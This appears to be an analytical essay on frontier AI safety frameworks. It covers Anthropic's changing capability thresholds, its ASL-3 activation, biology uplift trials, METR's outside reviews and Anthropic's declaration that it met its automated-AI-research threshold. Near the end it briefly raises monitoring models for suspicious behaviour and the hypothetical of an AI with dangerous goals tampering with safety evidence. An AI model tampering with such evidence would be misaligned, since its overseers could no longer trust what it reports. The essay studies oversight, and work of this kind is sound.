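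Google DeepMind similarly may count the extra risk from releasing a model as low if other publicly available models are just as capable and have few safeguards. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework required safeguards for Critical models during development, but according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI had not yet specified what they would be. It would therefore have to define part of its response after a model had reached the threshold.

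### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law doesn't set the thresholds, but a developer that ignores its own framework, or makes materially false statements about its compliance, can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

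The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. For their most advanced models, signatories must define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They must leave a safety margin and go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached, so they are forecasting when their own null predictions will fail.

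### Are the thresholds specific enough?

Most trigger levels are too vaguely worded to make a good bet. Karnofsky's example had a success rate, a budget and a time limit. Anthropic's threshold for known types of weapon specifies the users' education but not how much the model must improve their chances. Anthropic concedes that it can't say in detail beforehand which tests will decide whether a model has passed a threshold, and Google DeepMind expects its assessments to involve some subjective analysis. Marcus and Brundage also used vague wording, but they agreed on a panel to interpret it, whereas each company interprets its own thresholds.

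One proposed remedy is a common list of precursor capabilities, the smaller abilities a model is likely to gain on the way to a dangerous one. The researcher Matteo Pistillo argued in 2025 that standards bodies should draw up this list for companies' policies to refer to. A precursor to expert weapons advice might be the ability to work out from a photograph of a laboratory project what has gone wrong, which Karnofsky mentions as a possible test. With a shared list, outsiders could compare companies, and no company could quietly replace a test its model was about to pass.

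Anthropic used to fix more of its tests in advance, but gave this up in 2024 because such tests could miss new risks or be much stricter than the real danger required. A list of precursors could have the same faults. A model might have every ability on the list and still be unable to combine them, or might become dangerous by a route that nobody had listed. These are good reasons not to rely on the list alone, but it could still serve as a minimum. A company whose model had the listed precursors would have to investigate, and could also look for danger elsewhere.

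METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers the policies of twelve companies, most of which compare test results with thresholds they have described. If a threshold is described vaguely, the comparison is unclear too. The twelve companies also use different wording, which makes it hard to tell whether two of them mean the same thing.

### Who would declare a costly breach?

Rule-out tests make it easier for a company to avoid declaring a costly breach, because a model is more likely to fail when testing is careless. This can happen without anyone lying, since managers only need to decide that the testers have done enough.

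An outside review of Anthropic shows how hard such cases are to judge. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low. But METR, which had seen a good deal of non-public data, also thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time." This shows why someone outside the company should look at the evidence, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic's incentives affected its judgment, since honest people can disagree about a borderline case.

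Companies do sometimes declare breaches. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. In November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI research, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). Neither declaration obliged the company to stop work. OpenAI had to add safeguards, and Anthropic's promises of delay also depend on its competitors. The declarations are evidence that companies will admit to a breach when the consequences are bearable, but they are much weaker evidence of what companies would do under Karnofsky's stricter rule. Lighter consequences may lead to more honest declarations, but they also give less protection when the danger is real.

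Independent judges would help with this problem without lowering the penalty. Anthropic's policy requires reviewers to have no financial interest in the company, no close personal ties to anyone there, and the trust's approval. It also gives at least 200 employees access to each full risk report and lets staff report violations anonymously. But Anthropic has some control over whether a review is compulsory. It must get one if its report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out important information, but it decides whether the model is highly capable. A company that wrongly denied a breach could therefore avoid the review that might have caught the mistake, unless the trust asked for one. METR's review went ahead anyway, and came out five days before Anthropic's filing.

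### Alarms that passed without a pause

Some critics point to how companies have treated their earlier thresholds. Anthropic's 2023 policy would have required stronger safeguards for a model capable of "autonomous replication and adaptation", roughly the ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. In 2024, the company turned this threshold into a checkpoint that only prompts further testing and faster preparation. It had decided that these abilities, at the level it originally had in mind, did not need the stronger safeguards.

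OpenAI also changed what its highest level requires. Under the framework that Karnofsky described in 2024, the company could not continue developing a model that still scored "critical" after safeguards. Version 2 instead requires safeguards during development. Astra went on sale two days after OpenAI placed it at the Critical level. This may not have broken the old rule, which counted only the risk left after safeguards, but it would have surprised anyone who had read "critical" in 2024 as the point where development stops.

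The critics propose "retroactive if-then commitments". Companies would ask what people several years ago would have considered a reason to stop, then act as if they had promised to stop at that point. The aim is to counter people's tendency to get used to each new ability.

Nobody recorded most of these thresholds at the time. Critics who choose them now already know what AI can do, so they are making the postdictions that preregistration is meant to prevent. Some of the old thresholds were also poor warning signs. The proposal is stronger if it is limited to thresholds that companies published. A company that relaxed one would then have to explain what it had learned about the danger, apart from the fact that its models were getting close. Anthropic said in 2024 that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. That is an honest account of why the first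 threshold was crude, but it is not evidence that the new one is safe.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause does not cover development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants the industry to slow down but still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He describes the steps Anthropic has taken as voluntary, so the pause is better evidence that a company will choose to hold back a model than that a capability threshold can make it do so.

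## What did companies do when tests could no longer rule a dangerous capability out?

In May 2025, Anthropic had to decide how to release Claude Opus 4 without knowing whether the model could help people make biological weapons. Its policy at the time grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). All of Anthropic's earlier models had run under ASL-2, which included training them to refuse dangerous requests. ASL-3 was for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Perrigo, in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, called the launch the policy's first real test.

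Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 on 22 May without having found that the model had reached the threshold for those safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the step as a precaution. The policy required the stronger safeguards if a model had reached the threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it.

### The tests of Claude Opus 4

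The most realistic test reported in Anthropic's system card was a planning exercise. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. Specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte marked the plans. The internet-only group averaged 25%, the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, and the group with Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, averaged 42%.

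| Test | Bar | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning exercise, compared with the internet group | Up to 2.8 times as good: acceptable. At least 5 times: significant extra risk | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| Two long virology tasks | Below 50%: capability ruled out. Above 80%: capability shown | 83% and 72% | 55% and 63.5% |
| Virology troubleshooting questions | The experts' average, 22.1% | Above | Above |
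| 33 questions about biological weapons | Better than experts on at least 27 | 17 | 17 |
| Four sets of laboratory questions | Human level on all four | Reached on three | Close on three |

These results are inconclusive. Opus 4 passed the upper bar on one virology task and scored between the two bars on the other. It fell far short on the weapons questions and did slightly worse than its predecessor, though Anthropic thought the human marking made those scores unreliable. The troubleshooting questions were no longer useful because the previous Claude model had already beaten the experts on them.

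In the planning exercise, the group using Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the internet group, which on a strict reading was acceptable because it was below the threshold of 2.8. Anthropic decided that the result was too close to the threshold to rule out a dangerous capability, which was sensible with such small groups. If the internet group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same Opus 4 score would have given a ratio of almost 2.9. On the other hand, every participant made at least one critical error.

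Ho and Berg (2025) pointed out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that the upper, fivefold bar might be impossible for a model to reach. If marks stop at 100%, nobody can do more than four times as well as a group that averaged 25%. Anthropic had not published the marking scheme or the range of possible marks, so outsiders could not tell whether the bar made sense.

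Sonnet 4 scored between the lower and upper thresholds on both virology tasks, where Anthropic's rule called for further evaluation. Anthropic released it under ASL-2 anyway. Its reasons included the results of the planning exercise, which it had run on an earlier and probably weaker version of Sonnet 4. Anthropic planned more testing but did not expect to change its decision. The contrast between Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 seems to have mattered more than the thresholds did. Some of the outside experts who tested Opus 4 had reported that it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before.

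After launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet earlier that year, Anthropic had already decided to put its next most advanced model under ASL-3, even if it had not determined that the model needed those safeguards. It wanted to have them working before they were necessary and to practice improving them. The activation is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a test result can force a company to act.

Anthropic added classifiers, which are separate AI models that read requests and answers and block a narrow range of dangerous content. It also described more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held the model's weights. Anthropic reserved the right to remove these protections if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold, but instead it extended them to later models, first to Opus 4.1, again "as a precautionary measure". For Claude Opus 5, in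 2026, Anthropic said it would "treat the model as having" the ability to help with known weapons.

These safeguards had a large gap. From May 2025 until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors gave Anthropic feedback on its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Roughly 50,000 people had access to those platforms. Anthropic had been cautious in judging whether the condition for its safeguards was met, but it did not fully apply them for eleven months.

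### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. It treated the system as High capability in biology and chemistry and switched on the matching safeguards. In the system card, OpenAI called this a precautionary approach and acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which was OpenAI's definition of High capability.

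Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, published that August, reported that the model had reached an early warning threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This was a weaker statement than OpenAI's, because Google DeepMind sets its early warning thresholds below the critical level, but it still meant the company could no longer treat the danger as remote.

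The three companies relied on many of the same tests, so their decisions are not independent confirmation that the danger was real. Ho and Berg found that automatically marked question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's published biology tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's, and that three public sets were the most common. Models had nearly reached the maximum score on two of the three. If those questions were a poor guide to real weapons work, all three companies would have been misled in the same way.

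Ho and Berg concluded that the tests gave no strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but that Anthropic was still largely justified. These conclusions are compatible because the policy depended only on whether Anthropic could rule the ability out. They also found that four of the eight developers they examined (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published nothing about testing for biological risks. A rule triggered by test results puts most of the burden on the developers that test most thoroughly, because those that don't test have no awkward results to explain.

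### The zone of ambiguity

In February 2026, Anthropic called this predicament the "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but it couldn't use those results to make a strong argument that the risk was high either.

If a dangerous model passes a test 98% of the time and a harmless one now passes it 95% of the time, a pass raises a 10% probability that a model is dangerous to only 10.3%.

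Anthropic had expected that a company reaching a threshold would add its own safeguards and use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. Karnofsky (2026), who led the work on Anthropic's new policy, admits in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had overestimated what tests could show. More than nine months after activating ASL-3, he wrote, the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single threshold that a model would cross early enough for companies to prevent the danger but late enough for everyone to see it.

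Anthropic had already faced the same difficulty at the next level up. To judge whether Opus 4 could help experts design new weapons, it used a set of questions about unusual ways of engineering harmless organisms. The group that wrote the questions expected human experts to score about 10%. Opus 4 scored 45%, but nobody knew what score would indicate danger, so Anthropic compared the result with the previous model's 41% and took the similarity as weak reassurance. Anthropic warned in the system card that if each model only has to resemble the last one, a series of small steps can cross an important threshold without any single step causing concern.

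### A laboratory trial that ended too late

Better evidence would have to come from trials in which people do real laboratory work. Anthropic had supported an extensive one and reported that the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. It did not name the trial. The closest published match is by the nonprofit Active Site, whose funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which the large developers share safety research. The two may be different trials, because Karnofsky described the results of Anthropic's as "forthcoming" six days after the date on Active Site's paper.

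*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Of these, 76 could use only the internet, and 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Opus 4, with the safety classifiers off. The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025, on harmless tasks that resembled the steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions on how to do the tasks. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

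The preregistered main measure was completing all three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five people without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly on growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%. They also got further through almost every stage of the work. In an analysis planned after the results were in, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

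So few people finished that the main result is weak evidence. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they calculated that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It would therefore find no significant difference about 64% of the time if AI doubled the odds, and about 95% of the time if AI had no effect, which is a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 in favor of no effect. Against a tripling of the odds, the ratio is about 3.5. The result makes a very large effect less likely but leaves a moderate one possible. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could have changed the main result.

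The trial may have understated the models' ability because participants used them poorly. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those in the AI group never uploaded a picture, which might have helped a model spot a problem. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. A terrorist might use AI just as poorly at first, but a determined one would have more than eight weeks to improve. By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that access to AI substantially helped novices with biology problems they could solve on a computer. The obstacle in Active Site's trial may have been the hands-on lab work, since a chatbot can describe a technique but can't demonstrate it.

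Four new frontier models came out during the trial, according to a co-author writing for METR (2026). Participants got two of the newer models partway through, which helped keep the trial current but meant that it did not test a fixed set of models. By the time the paper appeared in February 2026, Anthropic's best public model was Claude Opus 4.6, so any null prediction the trial supported was about models that newer ones had already replaced.

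The trial cost $1.9 million, and a team of four worked on it for over a year. The METR article proposes running such trials about twice a year, rather than for every release, to check whether the quick tests are still a good guide. This would work only where a company can tighten its safeguards afterwards. It would not help if the model's weights have been published, or if the harm could happen before the next trial ends.

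### Anthropic rewrites its policy

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, published on 24 February 2026, dropped the implied promise to pause. It also separated the company's own plans from its advice to the industry. It kept the ASL-3 protections for models that might help with known weapons, so the company no longer needed to settle whether a particular model had reached that level.

Anthropic had three reasons for changing its rules. Ambiguous test results weakened its public case for joint action, governments had become more interested in competitiveness than safety, and a single company might be unable to provide the safeguards required at the next levels. In one study, the research organisation RAND had judged the highest standard of protection against theft by foreign states "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept its old rules and defined the higher safeguards so that they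 were easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine their purpose.

Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the matching security ready by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or doing something equally drastic. He also argues that the public would see a pause during the zone of ambiguity as a false alarm. He may be right about that, but the old rule had put the burden of proof on Anthropic, which gave up the rule for the higher levels shortly before it expected to need it.

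Anthropic replaced the pause with a promise to issue a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's public models and any internal ones that add significant risk, and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify going ahead. Anthropic must also acknowledge in the report when a model poses significant risk, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. A separate roadmap lists safety goals that Anthropic will publicly grade its progress on but does not treat as hard commitments.

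Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the new policy, rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". For new kinds of weapon, it gave "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Graded judgments like these suit uncertain evidence better than a yes or no, but they are much harder to prove wrong because no particular test result would contradict "low". There is also no fixed safeguard that a rise to "moderate" would trigger.

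Researchers at GovAI disliked Anthropic's new policy at first but came to view it more favorably. They valued the reports' coverage of internal models, which can be dangerous before anyone outside the company has used them. They also noted that Anthropic had not weakened any existing safeguard and had promised to make a significant effort to match better ones at other companies at comparable cost. They had never thought a pause very likely. Since 2024, a footnote had allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protections.

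GovAI's main worry was that Anthropic would now be more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a costly and therefore believable signal of danger, while a report in which Anthropic acknowledges high risk and defends the release anyway would attract much less attention. The reports also depend mostly on Anthropic's account of itself. GovAI argues that if the problem is that no company can afford to act alone, Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation than it has.

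Other critics were angrier. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi wrote that Anthropic had abandoned many promises, including the promise not to proceed when that would be dangerous. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees saying that the policy was an explicit commitment and that outsiders should hold the company to it. The footnote is a poor answer to this complaint, because Anthropic's May 2025 report on ASL-3 had introduced the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and Karnofsky accepts that the company is responsible for the impression it gave.

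Yudkowsky said he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy, and asked people to remember that he had been right to call it empty. In the discussion of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader was willing to give him credit but reasonably asked where he had said so in advance.

### A restriction without a threshold

In April 2026, less than two months after the new policy took effect, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, for use in securing their own software, because it judged the model to be so much better at hacking. The policy had no trigger level for hacking, which had never been one of its formal categories. GovAI notes that earlier versions had listed it only as a capability under "active assessment", and that version 3.0 had removed the listing.

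In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* reviewed the public evidence and estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws. It found the practical gain in discovering flaws unclear.

The episode is evidence that a company may act even when no written rule forces it to. But because Anthropic had declared no threshold for hacking, outsiders could not check whether it had acted at the right point, or whether an earlier model should have had the same treatment. The size of the jump also matters for companies that do set trigger levels, because a safety margin based on six months of normal progress would not have been enough for a model that arrived seven months ahead of trend.

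## Has Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research been met?

Anthropic declared on 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. A day earlier, it had published its judgment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met it. Both can be true because the threshold covers the pace of Anthropic's overall progress as well as the ability of any one model. The declaration is harder to verify, because Anthropic has rewritten the threshold several times and keeps most of the best evidence confidential.

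The threshold exists because AI that speeds up AI research could bring about every other dangerous ability before companies are prepared for it. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps build a better one faster.

### How the wording changed

Anthropic added the threshold to its policy in October 2024, for systems that could "significantly advance AI development". In March 2025 it split the threshold into two levels. A model would reach the lower level if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and the upper level if it could dramatically speed up the growth of effective compute.

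By February 2026 the lower level was hard to apply. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but admitted that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced both levels.

| Version | What would meet the threshold | Effect on the bar | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | AI that significantly advances AI development | New | Progress could outpace the company's ability to assess risks |
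| 2.1, March 2025 | Lower level: replacing an entry-level researcher. Upper level: dramatic acceleration | Clarified | To show which abilities need safeguards beyond ASL-3 |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Raised, because the entry-level test disappeared | Part of a general rewrite |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Doubling the pace at which AI improves, not researchers' productivity | Clarified, in favor of the harder reading | Readers had found the wording ambiguous |
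| 3.4, July 2026 | A doubling that also seems likely to lead to even faster progress | Raised | AI that only offsets a slowdown should not count |

Versions 3.2 and 3.3 changed other parts of the policy.

The change in version 3.1 matters more than it seems. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains the doubling with an example in which, in a normal year, computing grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. Two such years of progress in one would mean 81-fold growth. If AI doubled only the pace of algorithmic progress, efficiency would grow ninefold and effective compute 27-fold, which is a year and a half of normal progress. If computing kept growing at its usual rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast as before to meet the threshold.

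Anthropic described this change on its website as minor, but in the policy's changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes". If the February wording referred to researchers' productivity, the new threshold was much higher.

The July change excluded cases where AI doubles the pace of progress compared with what it would have been, but progress doesn't visibly accelerate. This would happen if progress would have fallen to half its old pace without AI, and AI's help kept it constant. Anthropic decided that this should not count because such a trend might simply continue. It wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, which it admits "has proven difficult to operationalize".

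That is a fair reason for a threshold about runaway progress. But a company in that position would still depend on AI for much of its research, perhaps including research on whether its models are safe. The changed threshold therefore doesn't cover a situation that deserves some response. Anthropic concedes in the policy that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with lighter requirements, might be sensible. The former entry-level researcher threshold was an earlier one, though it was also hard to measure.

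The current threshold can be met in two ways. The first is for Anthropic's models to become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost. The second is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. Much of the threshold therefore depends on estimates of what would have happened without AI.

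### A factor of 1.97

Anthropic published its second Risk Report in August 2026. By then, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code in the company's products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic judged that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. SiliconANGLE reported that the company was "less confident in this assessment" than before. The report also covered Model 2, which was not available to the public. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described it as apparently more powerful than Mythos.

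In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR agreed with Anthropic's previous report that the risk in February was very low but found that Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion. Models had reached the top of most of the tests, so Anthropic's judgment rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

METR saw both the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was more hesitant in the private version. Its central estimate was just below 2, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

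Using one of the leading indicators in the private report, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR thought Anthropic would have informed readers better by describing the figure as about two instead of below two. This is right, because nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Anthropic's public statement was accurate, but it gave readers no idea how close the company was to the threshold.

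METR concluded only that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July, and Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. The threshold's new wording had taken effect only a week earlier. There is no evidence that Anthropic changed the wording to avoid a breach, but it is reasonable to ask whether it did, because the change came when Anthropic was close to the threshold.

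### What METR found in the autumn

METR published a second document on 5 November about Anthropic's progress up to October. From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic showed METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from training, and forecasts for a future model, and let it interview staff. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse requests, and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

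Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year before, but left out the restriction to well-specified tasks. METR had much less evidence about open-ended work, where a researcher has to decide which question is worth asking.

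| Evidence | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index | Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 | The interval covers only errors in the models' scores |
| The same index under other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast | Most of these versions fit about equally well |
| Informal staff polls on Slack | The best internal model made people about 12 times faster at their own work | Staff voted with emoji, on a different question |
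| METR's estimate of AI's share of the speed-up | About 80% by October | Subjective, and Anthropic's staff did not agree among themselves |

The poll result shows why Anthropic had to separate productivity from progress. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas with AI. The experiments still need computing time, though, and many fail. A person can easily work twelve times faster on some tasks while their company improves its models only twice as fast.

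Later progress on the capability index may also look faster because Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user had Claude redraw METR's chart and found that the points also fitted a sudden jump when Mythos arrived, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. METR had argued against a jump alone, partly because newer internal models kept up the faster pace, but a jump followed by a smaller acceleration remains possible. That would leave Anthropic short of a doubling on this measure.

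METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It thought other factors besides AI's help had probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI had since become the main cause. This agrees with Anthropic's view in August that something other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up but AI was helping to sustain it.

The public cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say where a redaction mattered, and it said readers had to rely on its judgment much more than was ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. As Anthropic's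 Responsible Scaling Officer, McCandlish shares the final decision about the threshold with the chief executive.

If the evidence shows how to speed up AI research, publishing it could cause the acceleration the threshold is meant to warn about. But the same argument would justify withholding the evidence when outsiders most need it.

### Twice as fast as what?

METR's figure of about 2 does not settle whether Anthropic met its own definition, because the two use different baselines. METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic's policy requires a comparison with the fastest extended progress made without significant help from AI. If that progress had been 20% faster than METR's average, an acceleration of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6.

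The policy also requires progress to be double the rate Anthropic would expect without AI. If progress is now twice its old pace and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, as METR estimated, then the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one, because other causes account for the remaining 20%. Progress would be 2 divided by 1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast as without AI. If AI's share of the increase stayed at 80%, Anthropic would have to progress at nearly 2.7 times its old pace to reach a factor of 2.

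However, this reading may be too strict. If progress had to be double what it would be without AI, AI would by definition have caused the doubling, and Anthropic would not need a separate clause about whether automation plausibly accounted for a substantial part of it. "The rate we'd expect" could instead mean the rate one would have forecast from earlier trends, in which case a factor of 2 is enough. Two careful judges could therefore accept all of METR's estimates and still disagree about whether the threshold had been met.

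Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not speaking for it, read her colleagues' assessment alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the answer was clear. She wrote that the threshold for dramatic acceleration seemed already to have been crossed. This is a reasonable conclusion from METR's estimates, especially since expected progress also counts, but not the only one.

### Fifteen days of filings

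Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in the autumn of 2026, so it had to describe its risks to investors. Zinner compared three versions of the relevant paragraph in its filings.

| Date | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Prospectus | It might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| 2 November | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and had failed to notice such an acceleration in time before |
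| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 system card | The model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | It had met the threshold |

Anthropic explained that its final decision reflected its expectations for future models and the general pace of its progress, not just its observations of current models, so the system card and the filing can both be correct. Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to replacing all of Anthropic's researchers, but the company could expect the pace of progress to double even if no single model doubled it.

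The August judgment can also be defended, because by November Anthropic had three more months of data and newer models on which to base its forecasts. But if the company already expected a doubling in August, it should have declared the breach then, because the policy in force since July counted an expected doubling as a breach. Its public statements do not show when its expectations changed.

Counting expectations makes sense for a threshold meant as a warning. Anthropic said in the filing that much of its evidence came from "lagging indicators". A new model's test scores show how fast research was going while its developers were building it, so a company that waits for several generations of scores may respond more than a year late. Anthropic also admitted that it had missed an earlier acceleration, which strengthens this argument.

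The disadvantage is that an expectation is much harder to check than an observation. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when. METR had seen forecasts for a future model but could not share them because of the redactions. Anthropic has in effect replaced a null prediction, that AI was not yet doubling its progress, with a positive forecast whose terms are secret. If AI is not doubling Anthropic's progress in 2027, outsiders will not be able to tell whether the forecast failed or was for a later date.

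When Zinner wrote on 12 November, Anthropic had not announced the declaration separately in its newsroom or on its policy page. Companies that sell shares can face lawsuits if they mislead investors about important risks, while Anthropic's safety policy is voluntary. The risk of lawsuits may have encouraged Anthropic to be frank, although it could equally have reached its decision that week for other reasons. The November amendment also dropped a sentence saying that Anthropic had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

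### What Anthropic now has to do

The declaration did not require Anthropic to stop anything, since it had dropped the old pause commitment in February. Its plans for this threshold include:

- ambitious research into protecting its models from the best-resourced attackers
- recording all critical AI development work and using AI to look for security threats, including suspicious behavior by staff or by the models themselves
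- testing its models' goals and behavior systematically, partly by examining their internal workings
- becoming better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the outsiders in its bug bounty programs combined

Anthropic must report its progress on these in its Risk Reports, subject to outside review. The reports come out every three to six months, so the next is due by mid-February 2027. Anthropic had already announced in April that it had launched the planned security research projects, so the threshold did not trigger that part of the response.

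Anthropic recommends much tougher standards for the whole industry. A developer past the threshold should make a strong argument that even teams backed by the most capable states could not do much more harm by using or stealing its models. The argument should also cover malicious insiders, including the chief executive, and the possibility that an AI with dangerous goals has tampered with the safety evidence. Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting these standards alone.

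The wording of the declaration could also affect two duties that Anthropic does treat as binding, the required outside review and the promises to delay development. Both depend on whether Anthropic concludes that a model is "highly capable", meaning past the threshold. If the company has crossed the threshold but no current model has, the review rule might still not cover a heavily redacted report on current models. The promises to delay apply sooner, because they cover a highly capable model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", but they still depend on what its competitors are doing. Anthropic said in the November filing that it was evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold, so it may not have settled these questions.

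### What the critics object to

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) was not surprised by METR's findings. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he thought a speed-up of about 2x had been obvious from what the companies were saying. He was more surprised that others had not expected it. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year.

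Mowshowitz mainly objects to the missing evidence. METR had found no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic had redacted the analysis behind this finding. This is probably the most important omission, because the policy requires Anthropic to judge whether an acceleration will soon be limited by a shortage of computing power or will feed on itself, which would be much more dangerous. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the full report. That would let outsiders examine the evidence without giving it to competitors, if Congress kept it secret.

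He also argues that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR's figures are too uncertain to support a date. Depending on the assumptions, the trend could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, and projections for a year ahead differ widely across that range.

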